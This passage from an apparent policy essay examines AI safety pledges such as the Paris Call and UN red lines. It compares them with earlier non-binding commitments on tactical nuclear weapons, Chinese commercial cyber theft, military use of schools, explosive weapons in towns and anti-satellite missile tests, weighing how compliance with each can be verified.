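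The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is the strongest sentence in the text and the hardest to apply. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with access for independent evaluators. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but nothing in the text would require the developer of such a model to stop.

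Donald Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said.

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France secured support from governments and companies for a second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive results, and to sharing information about serious incidents. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

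One promise in the Paris Call resembles a red line. Developers commit to building mechanisms to shut down their models' operations, even during training and internal use, but only operations "within their control". Mistral, which signed, publishes models that anyone can download, and it cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. The text also does not specify what would oblige a company to use the mechanism. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text contains no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, one of the red lines campaign's organisers, said it lacked teeth. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

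At a summit on AI safety in Barbados two weeks later, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline would fall in late 2027. The summit also issued a statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asking for more investment in the AI capacity of poorer countries.

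In early December 2026 the campaign had less than four weeks left. The General Assembly had not passed a resolution welcoming red lines, and no group of ministers had opened treaty negotiations. The September coalition is the obvious candidate to open them, since its members have already said publicly that thresholds matter. To turn that statement into a limit, they would have to name a threshold and say what a developer must do on reaching it. They could start with models sold or used in their own countries, where they can make rules without American or Chinese consent.

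## Pledges between great powers: nuclear withdrawals and commercial cyber theft

Most political commitments on AI are only a few years old, and there is little public evidence of whether anyone keeps those on military use. Two earlier commitments between rival powers have longer records, which outsiders have roughly quantified. In 1991 and 1992 the American, Soviet and Russian presidents announced that they would withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own countries' companies. Neither commitment was a treaty or provided for inspections.

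### What Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin announced

Tactical nuclear weapons are made for use on or near a battlefield. They include artillery shells, mines, torpedoes, depth charges, short-range missiles and some bombs. In 1991 the United States had nearly 5,000 of them overseas, mostly for NATO, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. The arms control treaties of the time covered only longer-range weapons.

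President George H. W. Bush announced the first cuts on television on 27 September 1991, in his *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (Bush, 1991). He ordered the American armed forces to make the cuts and asked Moscow to do the same. In his *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (Bush, 1992), he recalled that he had "directed" the cuts and "challenged" the Soviet leadership to follow. The American ambassador to the United Nations asked for the speech to go to every member state, in a *Letter dated 18 October 1991 from the Permanent Representative* (Pickering, 1991), which put the promise on the record but did not make it an agreement with anyone.

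Mikhail Gorbachev replied with Soviet cuts on 5 October. Boris Yeltsin confirmed them for Russia on 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, and added further cuts. The three sets of promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces' artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles | Bring home and destroy all | Destroy all the warheads |
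| Surface ships and attack submarines | Remove all in "normal circumstances" | Remove all to storage; Yeltsin promised to destroy a third of naval weapons |
| Naval aircraft based on land | Remove all in "normal circumstances" | Move to storage |
| Air defence missiles | No promise | Move warheads to storage; Yeltsin promised to destroy half |
| Air force bombs and missiles | Keep | Yeltsin promised to halve the stock, and to store the rest if the United States did something similar |

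The words "normal circumstances" let the United States put the weapons back on its ships in a crisis. The speeches also covered some long-range forces, including bombers, which both Bush and Gorbachev took off alert. Gorbachev also stopped nuclear testing for a year.

### Why three weeks were enough

Bush asked his advisers for proposals in early September 1991 and announced the resulting nuclear withdrawals about three weeks later. Gorbachev responded eight days after that. By comparison, the two countries had signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that July, nine years after talks opened.

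The Pentagon had already done some of the preparation. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes a study that the military's Joint Staff wrote for its chairman, Colin Powell, which recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and prone to trouble, and more accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff, under Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed the idea.

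During the attempted coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces, and Washington was unsure who controlled the arsenal. Tactical weapons were the greatest worry because they seemed the easiest to steal. Bush then ordered deeper cuts than either the Joint Chiefs or his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had recommended.

Pledges suited the emergency because each president could give the orders alone, without approval from the Senate or the Supreme Soviet. Neither had to match the other weapon for weapon, which would have taken a long time to negotiate, since the Soviet Union probably had at least twice as many. They also avoided any discussion of inspectors. Earlier treaties had counted missiles, bombers and submarines, which are large and fairly easy to see, but an agreement on artillery shells would have required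 inspectors inside the bunkers where both sides kept warheads. A treaty negotiation that began in September 1991 would very likely still have been under way when the Soviet Union dissolved that December.

### How many weapons went

Corin estimates that perhaps 17,000 weapons were withdrawn from service and calls these the deepest nuclear reductions to that date. The number is based on the work of Princeton researcher Joshua Handler, who estimated that the American tactical stockpile fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and that the Soviet, later Russian, stockpile fell from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. Corin's total fits the lower Soviet estimate, while the higher one would give nearly 24,000.

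Estimates of the starting number of warheads differ by several thousand, which shows how little anyone outside Moscow knew. The Arms Control Association gives an even wider range, from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, while the Federation of American Scientists uses roughly 15,000.

The American figures are better but also somewhat inconsistent. The United States said it would eliminate all 850 warheads for its Lance missile, but official records later showed that it had dismantled 1,170. The Arms Control Association says the tactical stockpile fell below 1,000 by the mid-1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Handler's figure of 1,670 in 2001 unless the two counted different things. Still, nobody seriously doubts that the United States carried out its main promises. It finished the withdrawals in 1992 and had destroyed around 2,000 ground-launched weapons by 2003.

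On the Soviet side, the return of weapons to Russia was the easiest part to confirm. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed in December 1991 to hand over the tactical weapons on their soil by 1 July 1992, and all three did so early. Ukraine stopped the transfers for some weeks that spring because it wanted assurance that Russia would destroy the weapons rather than keep them. It resumed after Russia agreed to let Ukrainian observers watch the destruction. Ukraine could insist on this because it still held some of the weapons, leverage that the United States did not have.

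*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia now has about 1,794 tactical warheads. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an estimate of 1,477 from the same group of researchers. The researchers raised their estimate to fit the total of "up to 2,000" that US Strategic Command published in March 2026, so the difference does not mean that Russia built 300 warheads. They say they have little confidence in the figure and warn that governments and analysts tend to repeat one another's numbers.

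### Judging Russia without inspections

Russia says it kept its promises but has released little evidence. At a conference in 2000 it said it had "fully and consistently" carried them out. In 2004 its foreign ministry said it had "liquidated" more than half of the warheads concerned, and in 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev gave percentages for each service. The table shows these beside the estimates by Kristensen and colleagues for 2026.

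| Promise | Verkhovtsev's account in 2007 | Estimated warheads in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy all warheads for ground forces | Russia had committed itself to removing them "completely" | About 232, for short- and intermediate-range missiles |
| Destroy half of the air defence warheads | 60 per cent cut in "missile defense troops" | About 307, including coastal defence and Moscow's missile shield |
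| Halve the air force's tactical weapons | 50 per cent cut | About 488 |
| Destroy a third of naval tactical weapons | 30 per cent cut on nuclear submarines | About 767 |

The percentages are close to what Yeltsin promised, but they cannot be checked because the underlying totals are unpublished. The naval figure covers only submarines.

The promise on ground forces is the most in doubt, because it was a complete ban and any remaining warhead breaks it. Russia has equipped about 13 brigades with the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If even some of the 232 warheads are for Iskanders, Russia either kept tactical missile warheads that Gorbachev had promised to destroy or made new ones. But the number is an estimate, and satellite photographs can show launchers but not what is stored in the bunkers near them.

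Russia has also reversed some of the results of 1992 without clearly breaking a promise. In 2005 it told other governments that all its tactical nuclear weapons were on its own territory. It has since supplied Belarus with Iskander launchers and equipped Belarusian aircraft to carry nuclear bombs, and a nuclear storage site there appears to be almost finished. Neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin had promised to keep such weapons out of allied countries.

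The State Department has changed how it reports on Russia's compliance with the initiatives several times. In June 2005 it complained that Russia had not disclosed the fate of its nuclear artillery, mines, air defence warheads and naval aircraft weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the department's 2017 report on arms control did not repeat these concerns. The department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) had a chapter on the initiatives, but the 2024 and 2025 reports have none. The 2025 report warns that some findings appear only in its secret annexes, so the missing chapter does not clear Russia.

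The title of these reports reflects the legal difference between the two kinds of promise. The U.S. Department of State uses "compliance" and "violation" only for treaties, and "adherence" for political commitments. It considers similar factors when assessing both, including intelligence, open sources and the other government's statements.

Russia mainly objects to the American nuclear bombs in Europe, which numbered between 150 and 200 in 2016. The United States never promised to remove them. Russia made their withdrawal a condition for further talks on tactical weapons, and no such talks have produced results. In February 2026 the American under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

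Inspections would have narrowed this quarrel, though they might not have prevented it. Regular exchanges of data in the 1990s would have established the starting numbers and let each side test every later claim against them. Without a treaty, either side could also reverse its policy without giving notice. The United States may soon do so. Congress has told the navy to field a new nuclear cruise missile by 2034, and the navy plans to put it on attack submarines, which would end the practice Bush ordered in 1991.

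### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

Sceptics think the weapons would have been withdrawn without the pledges, and they have good evidence. The United States had retired several tactical systems before Bush made his pledge. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament and arms control expert, said in 1999 that the weapons Gorbachev and Yeltsin gave up were becoming obsolete and would have been retired anyway. The Soviet army had also started moving tactical weapons out of most of the republics in 1990, for its own reasons.

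Even if the weapons would have been withdrawn anyway, it might have happened ten years later. Wolfowitz's staff had been winning the argument for keeping nuclear artillery until the coup, and a Soviet general would have found it harder to give up weapons while American ones stayed in Germany. The initiatives probably affected when the weapons were withdrawn more than how many eventually were. Timing mattered most in the autumn of 1991, because the danger was that warheads would go missing while the Soviet state broke up.

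The evidence for reciprocity is also mixed. It worked where both militaries were content to lose the weapons. Gorbachev's reply followed Bush's list so closely and quickly that it is hard to believe he would have announced the same cuts that week without it. But Yeltsin's promise on the second half of the Russian air force's weapons, the only one he made expressly conditional, had no result because the United States kept its own air force's weapons.

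### What Obama and Xi agreed

By 2015 American officials had complained for years that Chinese hackers, some of them in the army, were stealing designs and business plans from American companies. In late August newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. China sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington for talks, and on 25 September Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement at the White House.

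The central commitment, as published by the White House, was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, set up a hotline, and hold regular meetings of senior officials.

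This prohibition is fairly precise for a political declaration, but it covers only theft with a commercial purpose. Neither government wanted to give up spying for military or political reasons, so the agreement does not restrict it. Earlier in 2015 the United States had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check files on about 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. The agreement would have allowed this theft, which was one of the most damaging in the history of American intelligence. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, admitted that his own agencies would have done the same given the chance.

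Violations are hard to identify because a stolen file can serve both military and commercial purposes. Suppose Chinese intelligence officers copy the design of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. They have kept the promise if they give it to engineers working on a fighter, but broken it if they give it to a state-owned company that makes airliners. The manufacturer sees the same intrusion either way, and the state-owned company may well build both aircraft.

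The phrase "knowingly support" leaves a second gap. A government that tolerates private hackers and does not ask where a useful document came from can say it did not know the document was stolen.

Despite these gaps, other governments wanted the same promise. Britain obtained a similar one from China in October 2015, and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies adopted nearly the same sentence that November.

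### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best public evidence on what happened next came from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its clients. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 hacking groups that the company suspected of operating from China or supporting China's interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, the company identified 262 network break-ins by these groups, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries and territories.

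The company also counted the intrusions active in each month. The count fell from a peak of more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The peak is high for a total of 262 intrusions, presumably because an intrusion that lasted six months was counted in all six.

FireEye's figures covered only its own clients and what its products detected, so the sample changed as its customers did. It attributed intrusions using the hackers' tools, targets, working hours and the language settings in their code, and acknowledged that some of these clues could be faked. The blog emptywheel complained that FireEye gave little detail about where the fall had occurred, and pointed out that companies often discover a break-in months or years afterwards, so the recent numbers could still rise. Late discovery makes the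 figures from spring 2016 less reliable, but it does much less to explain a fall that was under way in 2014, since FireEye had had almost two years to find the missing cases.

FireEye had no obvious reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking, because it sold protection against such attacks. In the summer of 2016 it cut its revenue forecast by more than $50 million and laid off staff, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. The lost business is consistent with the reported decline, though fewer attacks could also have been a convenient excuse for poor sales.

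The intrusions did not stop altogether. FireEye found that 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Three of them entered the networks of four firms connected with semiconductors. Another collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them out. FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave a network after the agreement in the cases it listed, but it may have missed them. In 2017 American prosecutors charged three Chinese hackers with crimes that included stealing navigation technology from the American company Trimble in January 2016, less than four months after the Rose Garden announcement. The charges did not accuse the Chinese government of directing them.

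### Why the intrusions fell

Chinese economic cyber-espionage against the U.S. began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their agreement. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its promise, but that does not show that the promise caused the decline. FireEye called the agreement only "one point amongst dramatic changes".

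American pressure is one explanation for the decline. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had brought such charges against another state's personnel. The date closely matches the start of the decline. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started it, with an executive order in April 2015 and the press reports that August. But the threat fits the further drop just before Xi's visit, a drop FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. NDTV reported that Kevin Mandia, who ran FireEye, named the sanctions threat among several causes that "all contributed to a positive result".

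Changes inside China are another possible explanation for the fall. Xi had been centralising control over the armed forces since he took power in late 2012, and his campaign against corruption punished officers who used state resources for private gain. Hacking a foreign company and selling the results to a local one fit that description. American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye's account (Sanger, 2016, *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*). However, the army's main reorganisation, which brought its cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force, took place on 31 December 2015, after most of the fall had happened.

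The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye described the threat in 2016 as smaller but "more focused, calculated", and one group had replaced its tools with stealthier ones after a report exposed them in late 2014. But the company found no coordinated change of methods across the groups, and some had changed nothing. Better concealment probably explains part of the drop of about 90 per cent, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

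The agreement cannot have caused a decline that began before it, but it may have helped keep the numbers down for a time. An official in Beijing who wanted to restrain the hackers could now point to Xi's own words, and American officials could raise complaints at regular meetings. After the second of these meetings, in June 2016, a senior American official told reporters that the talks had gone well but that Washington was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

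### The American findings of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the office that handles trade disputes, published an investigation of Chinese practices. It concluded that China was still conducting and supporting intrusions into the networks of American companies, and in a November update it said that China had not changed its conduct. The office was making a case for tariffs, so it had a strong incentive to interpret the evidence in the way least favorable to China.

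Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, gave a more careful account that same month. He said that the number of Chinese attacks had dropped sharply after the agreement, but that China's behaviour had since worsened and was by then well outside what the two countries had agreed.

On 20 December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men it said worked with China's Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Their group, which security companies call APT10, had broken into firms that run computer systems for other businesses and used that access to reach the clients. According to the indictment, this campaign began in about 2014. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said it violated the 2015 promise. Britain and other allies made similar accusations the same day. China denied the accusations, and neither man has stood trial.

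Officials who said the theft had resumed and those who said it had never stopped could both be right. Army units seem to have cut back from 2014, while hackers connected with the civilian intelligence service continued by a less noticeable route. FireEye's count would capture the army's cutback much better than the other hackers' continued theft. Relations between the United States and China had also deteriorated by 2018. The United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods that July, and a government that is already being penalized has less reason to behave well to avoid a penalty.

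### Reciprocity, threat and definition

The nuclear promises worked partly because both sides had something to give up. The United States had nothing comparable to offer on trade secrets because, by its own account, it did not steal them for its companies. It therefore could not threaten to start again if China cheated, and had to rely on indictments and sanctions instead. Those gave China a reason to cut back on theft, but only as long as Beijing thought that doing so would prevent them.

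AI in nuclear command is closer to the 1991 nuclear withdrawals than to commercial cyber theft, because the United States and China could both restrain themselves and would both suffer from an accident. Generals also had little wish to fight over the human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024, as with nuclear artillery in 1991. Reciprocity should therefore have a better chance than it had with trade secrets, if each side can tell what the other is doing.

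The definitions also differed. The nuclear pledges covered objects such as "all nuclear artillery shells," which someone taking inventory could identify. The cyber pledge covered theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages," which depended on what someone meant to do with a file. FireEye admitted that it often could not tell without seeing how the data was eventually used. Most limits on military AI resemble the cyber pledge because they depend on how people use a program. The same code can give a target list to an officer who studies it or to one who approves everything on it.

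AI differs most from both precedents in how hard it is to observe. Warheads need bunkers, guards and trucks, so even without inspectors, analysts can watch storage sites and estimate stockpiles to within hundreds of warheads rather than thousands. Hackers leave evidence on the victim's computers, and the victim can hire someone to find it. A command system that has started to recommend or make decisions by itself leaves a rival no such evidence, at least until it makes a serious mistake. AI is also easy to reinstate after it is withdrawn. The United States took about twelve years to finish destroying the weapons Bush gave up and would need years to replace them, while an army could remove software before an inspection and reinstall it the same evening.

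## Coalition pledges on schools, explosive weapons and anti-satellite tests

Rival powers made the promises on tactical nuclear weapons and trade secrets directly to each other. More often, a few governments write a declaration and invite others to join, as the United States did with military AI. Three earlier declarations of this kind now have a track record. They cover the military use of schools (2015), explosive weapons in towns and cities (2022), and missile tests that destroy satellites (2022). In each case, some of the states whose conduct matters most did not join. The declarations also differ greatly in how precisely they define what endorsing states gave up, and in how easily outsiders can tell when a state has broken its commitment.

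### Soldiers in classrooms

Armies use schools because they are solid buildings with kitchens, toilets and a yard for vehicles. International humanitarian law does not forbid soldiers from occupying them, but an occupied school can become a lawful target, sometimes while lessons continue elsewhere in the building.

Norway and Argentina led the work on the Safe Schools Declaration, which 37 states endorsed in Oslo on 29 May 2015. About 120 states have now endorsed it, whereas support for the REAIM texts has shrunk. The declaration's endorsers include Britain, France and Canada, and several countries that have had wars on their own soil, such as Afghanistan, Nigeria, South Sudan, Yemen and Ukraine. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not endorsed it.

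Endorsing states promise to use a set of guidelines and to bring them into national policy and military operations "as far as possible and appropriate". The guidelines themselves are firmer, and say that fighting forces should not use a functioning school in any way to support the military effort. A school closed for the weekend or the holidays still counts as functioning. Forces should use an abandoned or evacuated school only while they have no viable alternative. Putting a platoon in a village school during the summer holidays therefore goes against the guidelines, even if no children are nearby.

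Some armed forces have changed their written rules. New Zealand, one of the early endorsing states, now instructs its forces to use school buildings only when absolutely necessary, and to take all feasible steps to protect children if they do. Denmark's 2016 military manual calls for restraint. After the Central African Republic endorsed the Declaration, the UN peacekeeping mission there ordered its troops to stay out of schools and pressed armed groups to leave schools they had occupied. In Afghanistan, the education ministry used the Declaration to argue that another part of the government, the security forces, should move out of schools. Such appeals did not always succeed. In 2016, a year after Afghanistan endorsed the Declaration, Human Rights Watch found both government forces and the Taliban occupying schools in Baghlan province.

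### What the school figures can show

The Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack, a group of UN agencies and charities that campaigned for the Declaration, also tracks military use of schools and universities. It reported that such use fell from roughly 160 cases in 2015 to 80 in 2018 in the conflict-affected countries that endorsed the Declaration in its first year. Worldwide, the number of cases later rose again. Much of the increase came from Myanmar, which had not endorsed. By mid-March 2021, six weeks after the country's coup, UN agencies and Save the Children had counted more than 60 schools and campuses occupied by the security forces.

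These two facts do not show that the Declaration works. Endorsing states chose to join, and governments that already meant to keep their troops out of schools had the least reason not to. Myanmar's generals would presumably have occupied the campuses whatever an earlier government had signed. The count also includes armed groups, which cannot endorse the Declaration, so it may fall because a militia lost a town. Some decline was also likely anyway, because 2015 was a violent year in several of these countries.

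The bias can also work against the Declaration, because many of the early endorsing states were at war and a raw total of incidents would make it look like a failure. Better evidence would come from a single country where an order followed the endorsement and soldiers then left particular buildings. The Central African case fits this description, although the peacekeepers who gave the order answered to the United Nations and not to the endorsing government.

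Ukraine is the hardest case for the Safe Schools Declaration, which it endorsed in 2019 and Russia has never endorsed. In August 2022 Amnesty International reported signs of past or present military activity at 22 of the 29 schools its researchers visited near the front. The report caused a furious argument, and an outside review later criticised its legal conclusions. The schools had closed to pupils when the invasion began, so Ukraine could invoke the exception for evacuated schools. It would then have to show that its troops had no viable alternative, which is hard for outsiders to judge when a town is under bombardment, but critics could still ask Ukraine whether it had met that condition.

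### How "avoid" lost its object

Explosive weapons kill by blast and flying metal over an area, so in a crowded street they mostly kill people other than the intended target. Acheson (2021), in *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration*, puts the civilian share of casualties in populated areas at 90 per cent. The weapons most dangerous to civilians, typically large aircraft bombs, heavy artillery and unguided rockets, have "wide area effects" because they are very powerful, inaccurate or fired in salvos.

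Campaigners, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General wanted governments to promise to avoid using explosive weapons in populated areas. That would have created a presumption against their use, so a commander would have needed a reason to depart from it. Ireland opened talks on a declaration in November 2019. *Impacts, not intentionality* (Acheson, 2020) describes how Ireland then turned the written submissions into a paper of draft elements, which governments discussed on 10 February 2020. Ireland wrote of "restricting" use in its drafts, and campaigners spent the next two years trying to get "avoid" back in. The United States, Britain and other military powers resisted because they did not want to stigmatise lawful weapons that their armies rely on.

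The final commitment of June 2022 still uses the word "avoid", but applies it to harm instead of weapons. Endorsing states will adopt policies and practices to help avoid civilian harm, "including by restricting or refraining as appropriate" from the use of explosive weapons in populated areas when that use may be expected to harm civilians. Campaigners gained the word "refraining", which was stronger than anything in the earlier drafts, and a commitment that covers all explosive weapons, not only those with wide area effects, but the qualifier "as appropriate" undoes most of that gain.

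Suppose an enemy mortar team is firing from the courtyard of an apartment block, and the opposing battery commander has heavy howitzers. Under a policy of avoidance, the commander would first look for another way to stop the mortar, such as a guided munition or an infantry patrol, and would have to justify using the howitzers. The text as adopted has its origins in a prohibition but sets only a standard of practice, so the commander could fire twenty shells instead of forty and call that an appropriate restriction.

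Eighty-three states endorsed the declaration in Dublin on 18 November 2022, according to *Political Response*, a page by the campaign coalition International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW), though other counts have 82. The total has since reached about 90. The United States, Britain and France endorsed the declaration, but would be unlikely to endorse a presumption against artillery. Russia, China, India and Israel did not join. Ukraine did not endorse the declaration in Dublin either, although it has aligned itself with European Union statements in favour of it, according to the Explosive Weapons Monitor, a research project that follows the subject for the campaign. Palestine endorsed the declaration, calling it a positive step towards an avoidance policy (Explosive Weapons Monitor's *Palestine*).

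### What the monitor has found, and endorsing states at war

Simon Coveney, then Ireland's foreign minister, said at the ceremony that implementing the declaration "will change how militaries operate in populated areas", according to INEW's account two years later. Article 36, a British advocacy group that had worked for the declaration, more cautiously treated it as an agenda for "progressive realisation", meaning governments would review and rewrite their policies over time.

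The best information on whether endorsing states have implemented the explosive weapons declaration comes from a survey of those states in *Assessing Implementation of the Political Declaration* (Explosive Weapons Monitor, 2025). Only 32 states, a little over a third, replied. They were describing their own work, and those with something to report were probably the most likely to reply. The Monitor is independent of governments but not of the campaign, since Article 36, which is part of the campaign, drafted the assessment.

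Governments have at least kept meeting. Almost 90 states attended the first follow-up conference, in Oslo in 2024, where Norway's representative urged them to turn the commitments into action and said bombing continued in places including Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar (Explosive Weapons Monitor). For the second, in Costa Rica in November 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) proposed seven principles for implementation and said any endorsing state could adopt them, whatever the size of its military. In June 2026 the Explosive Weapons Monitor (2026) was still recommending that states adopt policy and practice with "clear limits" on use. The declaration was meant to produce roughly these changes, so the recommendation suggests that few states had made them.

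Civilian harm from explosive weapons did not ease after the declaration. In 2024 armies and armed groups used these weapons in more than 70 countries and territories, killing or injuring tens of thousands of civilians, according to INEW's *Assessing Global Implementation of the EWIPA Political Declaration*. States and groups that had not endorsed the declaration were responsible for much of this, so it is poor evidence against the declaration, and the conduct of endorsing states is a better test.

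The United States has fought air campaigns in Yemen and Iran since it endorsed the Dublin declaration on explosive weapons. On 28 April 2025, an American strike hit a migrant detention centre in the Yemeni city of Saada, and the Houthi authorities said it killed 68 people. The damage was visible, but the public can't tell whether the strike broke the pledge, because that depends on what the planners expected to happen and what restrictions they thought appropriate. The law of war raises similar questions, but it has an established body of argument for answering them, to which the declaration adds little.

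Endorsing states also promise to have policies on civilian harm, and a breach of this procedural half of the commitment could be easier to see. The Pentagon published an ambitious plan for this in August 2022, three months before states endorsed the declaration in Dublin, so the declaration cannot have caused it. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to dismantle the offices carrying out the plan, and American officials don't seem to have treated the declaration as an obstacle.

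The Dublin declaration does not address supplying bombs to others. In May 2024 President Biden held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs to Israel because of the harm they would do in the crowded city of Rafah, which is the same reasoning the declaration uses. President Trump released the bombs in January 2025. Years of campaigning on the subject may have influenced Biden, but there is no sign that the declaration itself did.

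### A ban on one kind of missile test

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 that the United States would no longer conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". In such a test, a state fires a missile from Earth and shatters a satellite, almost always one of its own. Russia had conducted one in November 2021.

Nearly every word of the pledge limits what it covers. Two days later, John Hill of the Pentagon explained the wording at an event transcribed in CSIS's *Tracking Developments in Counterspace Weapons*. "Destructive" means that a satellite in orbit breaks up, and Hill's colleagues took the meaning of "break up" from a definition that space agencies already use. The pledge therefore allows a test in which the missile flies past its target. Astronomy's *U.S. pledges not to destroy its own satellites with missile tests* pointed out that it also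 allows one satellite to attack another, because "direct-ascent" covers only weapons launched from below. Lasers, jammers and missile defence tests are outside the pledge too. Because the pledge covers only "testing", a state may still develop these weapons and even use them in a war.

The drafters deliberately left out the word "debris". Hill said all space operations create debris, and adjectives such as "harmful" invite argument. Russia had already claimed that the fragments from its 2021 test were harmless, although the crew of the International Space Station had taken shelter. The pledge avoids this dispute because compliance depends only on whether a satellite has broken up.

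A state could still get around the pledge against anti-satellite tests by not calling a shootdown a test. In 2008 the United States shot down a failing spy satellite and said it was protecting people on the ground from the toxic fuel on board. A Chinese representative interviewed by Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, noted that the United States never called this a test and could do the same again.

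### Why everybody can see a breach

Missile-warning satellites detect the heat of an anti-satellite missile's launch. When the missile hits, the target breaks into hundreds or thousands of fragments, each in its own orbit. Several governments and private companies track the larger fragments by radar. Their paths all cross near the point of collision, so an analyst can trace them back to find out which satellite broke up and when. The debris remains in orbit as evidence for at least weeks and sometimes decades, and the state responsible has no means of removing it.

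Four states have destroyed satellites in this way, each once since 2007.

| Year | State | Approximate altitude | Tracked debris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | China | 860 km | More than 3,500 pieces |
| 2008 | United States | 250 km | About 175 pieces, all gone within two years |
| 2019 | India | 280 km | About 130 pieces, all gone within about three years |
| 2021 | Russia | 480 km | More than 1,800 pieces |

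Debris at lower altitudes falls out of orbit sooner because traces of air slow it down. More than 2,500 pieces from the Chinese test were still in orbit 18 years later, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing by Secure World Foundation, an American foundation that works on the safe use of space. They make up most of the remaining debris from all anti-satellite weapons tests. The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* counts 2,773 pieces still in orbit.

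Debris also gives other states a reason to complain, because it threatens every satellite whose orbit it crosses, including those of the testing state's allies. Operators who have to dodge it will learn which state created it. In June 2022 the International Space Station, with Russians on board, had to move to avoid fragments from the Russian test.

### Who pledged and who voted

Canada made the same pledge in May 2022, and the members of the European Union had followed by mid-2023. Sooi counted 37 states, including the United States, in October 2023, and the Secure World Foundation counted 38 in January 2025.

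The UN General Assembly resolution *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* called on all states to commit not to conduct such tests, and described this commitment as "an urgent, initial measure". It passed on 7 December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India abstained. Of the four states that have carried out these tests, only the United States supported the resolution or has made the pledge.

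About 120 governments have thus called on every country to make a pledge that they have not made themselves. According to Sooi, many developing countries lack the technical and legal staff to work out what a pledge would commit them to, and they have little reason to hurry because they have no anti-satellite missiles.

China and Russia objected that the resolution was too narrow, because it did not cover the development, deployment and use of anti-satellite weapons, and that only a treaty would be adequate. Russia takes the opposite view of treaties on autonomous weapons. Both countries also called the resolution unfair because the United States had proposed it only after perfecting the weapon. Their representatives were more candid in interviews with Sooi. The Chinese representative said that opposing the resolution did not mean planning a test, but that the option had value as a deterrent.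 The Russian representative mentioned the satellites helping Ukraine's army and said there were "enough tasty targets in space" to make the missiles useful. Both also more or less said that their governments would not support a rival's initiative.

### No destructive test since 2021

No state is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since Russia did so in November 2021. Every state that made the pledge has kept it, but China, India and Russia have also refrained without making it. Even before the pledge existed, eleven years passed between the American test and the Indian one, so a five-year pause might have been expected anyway.

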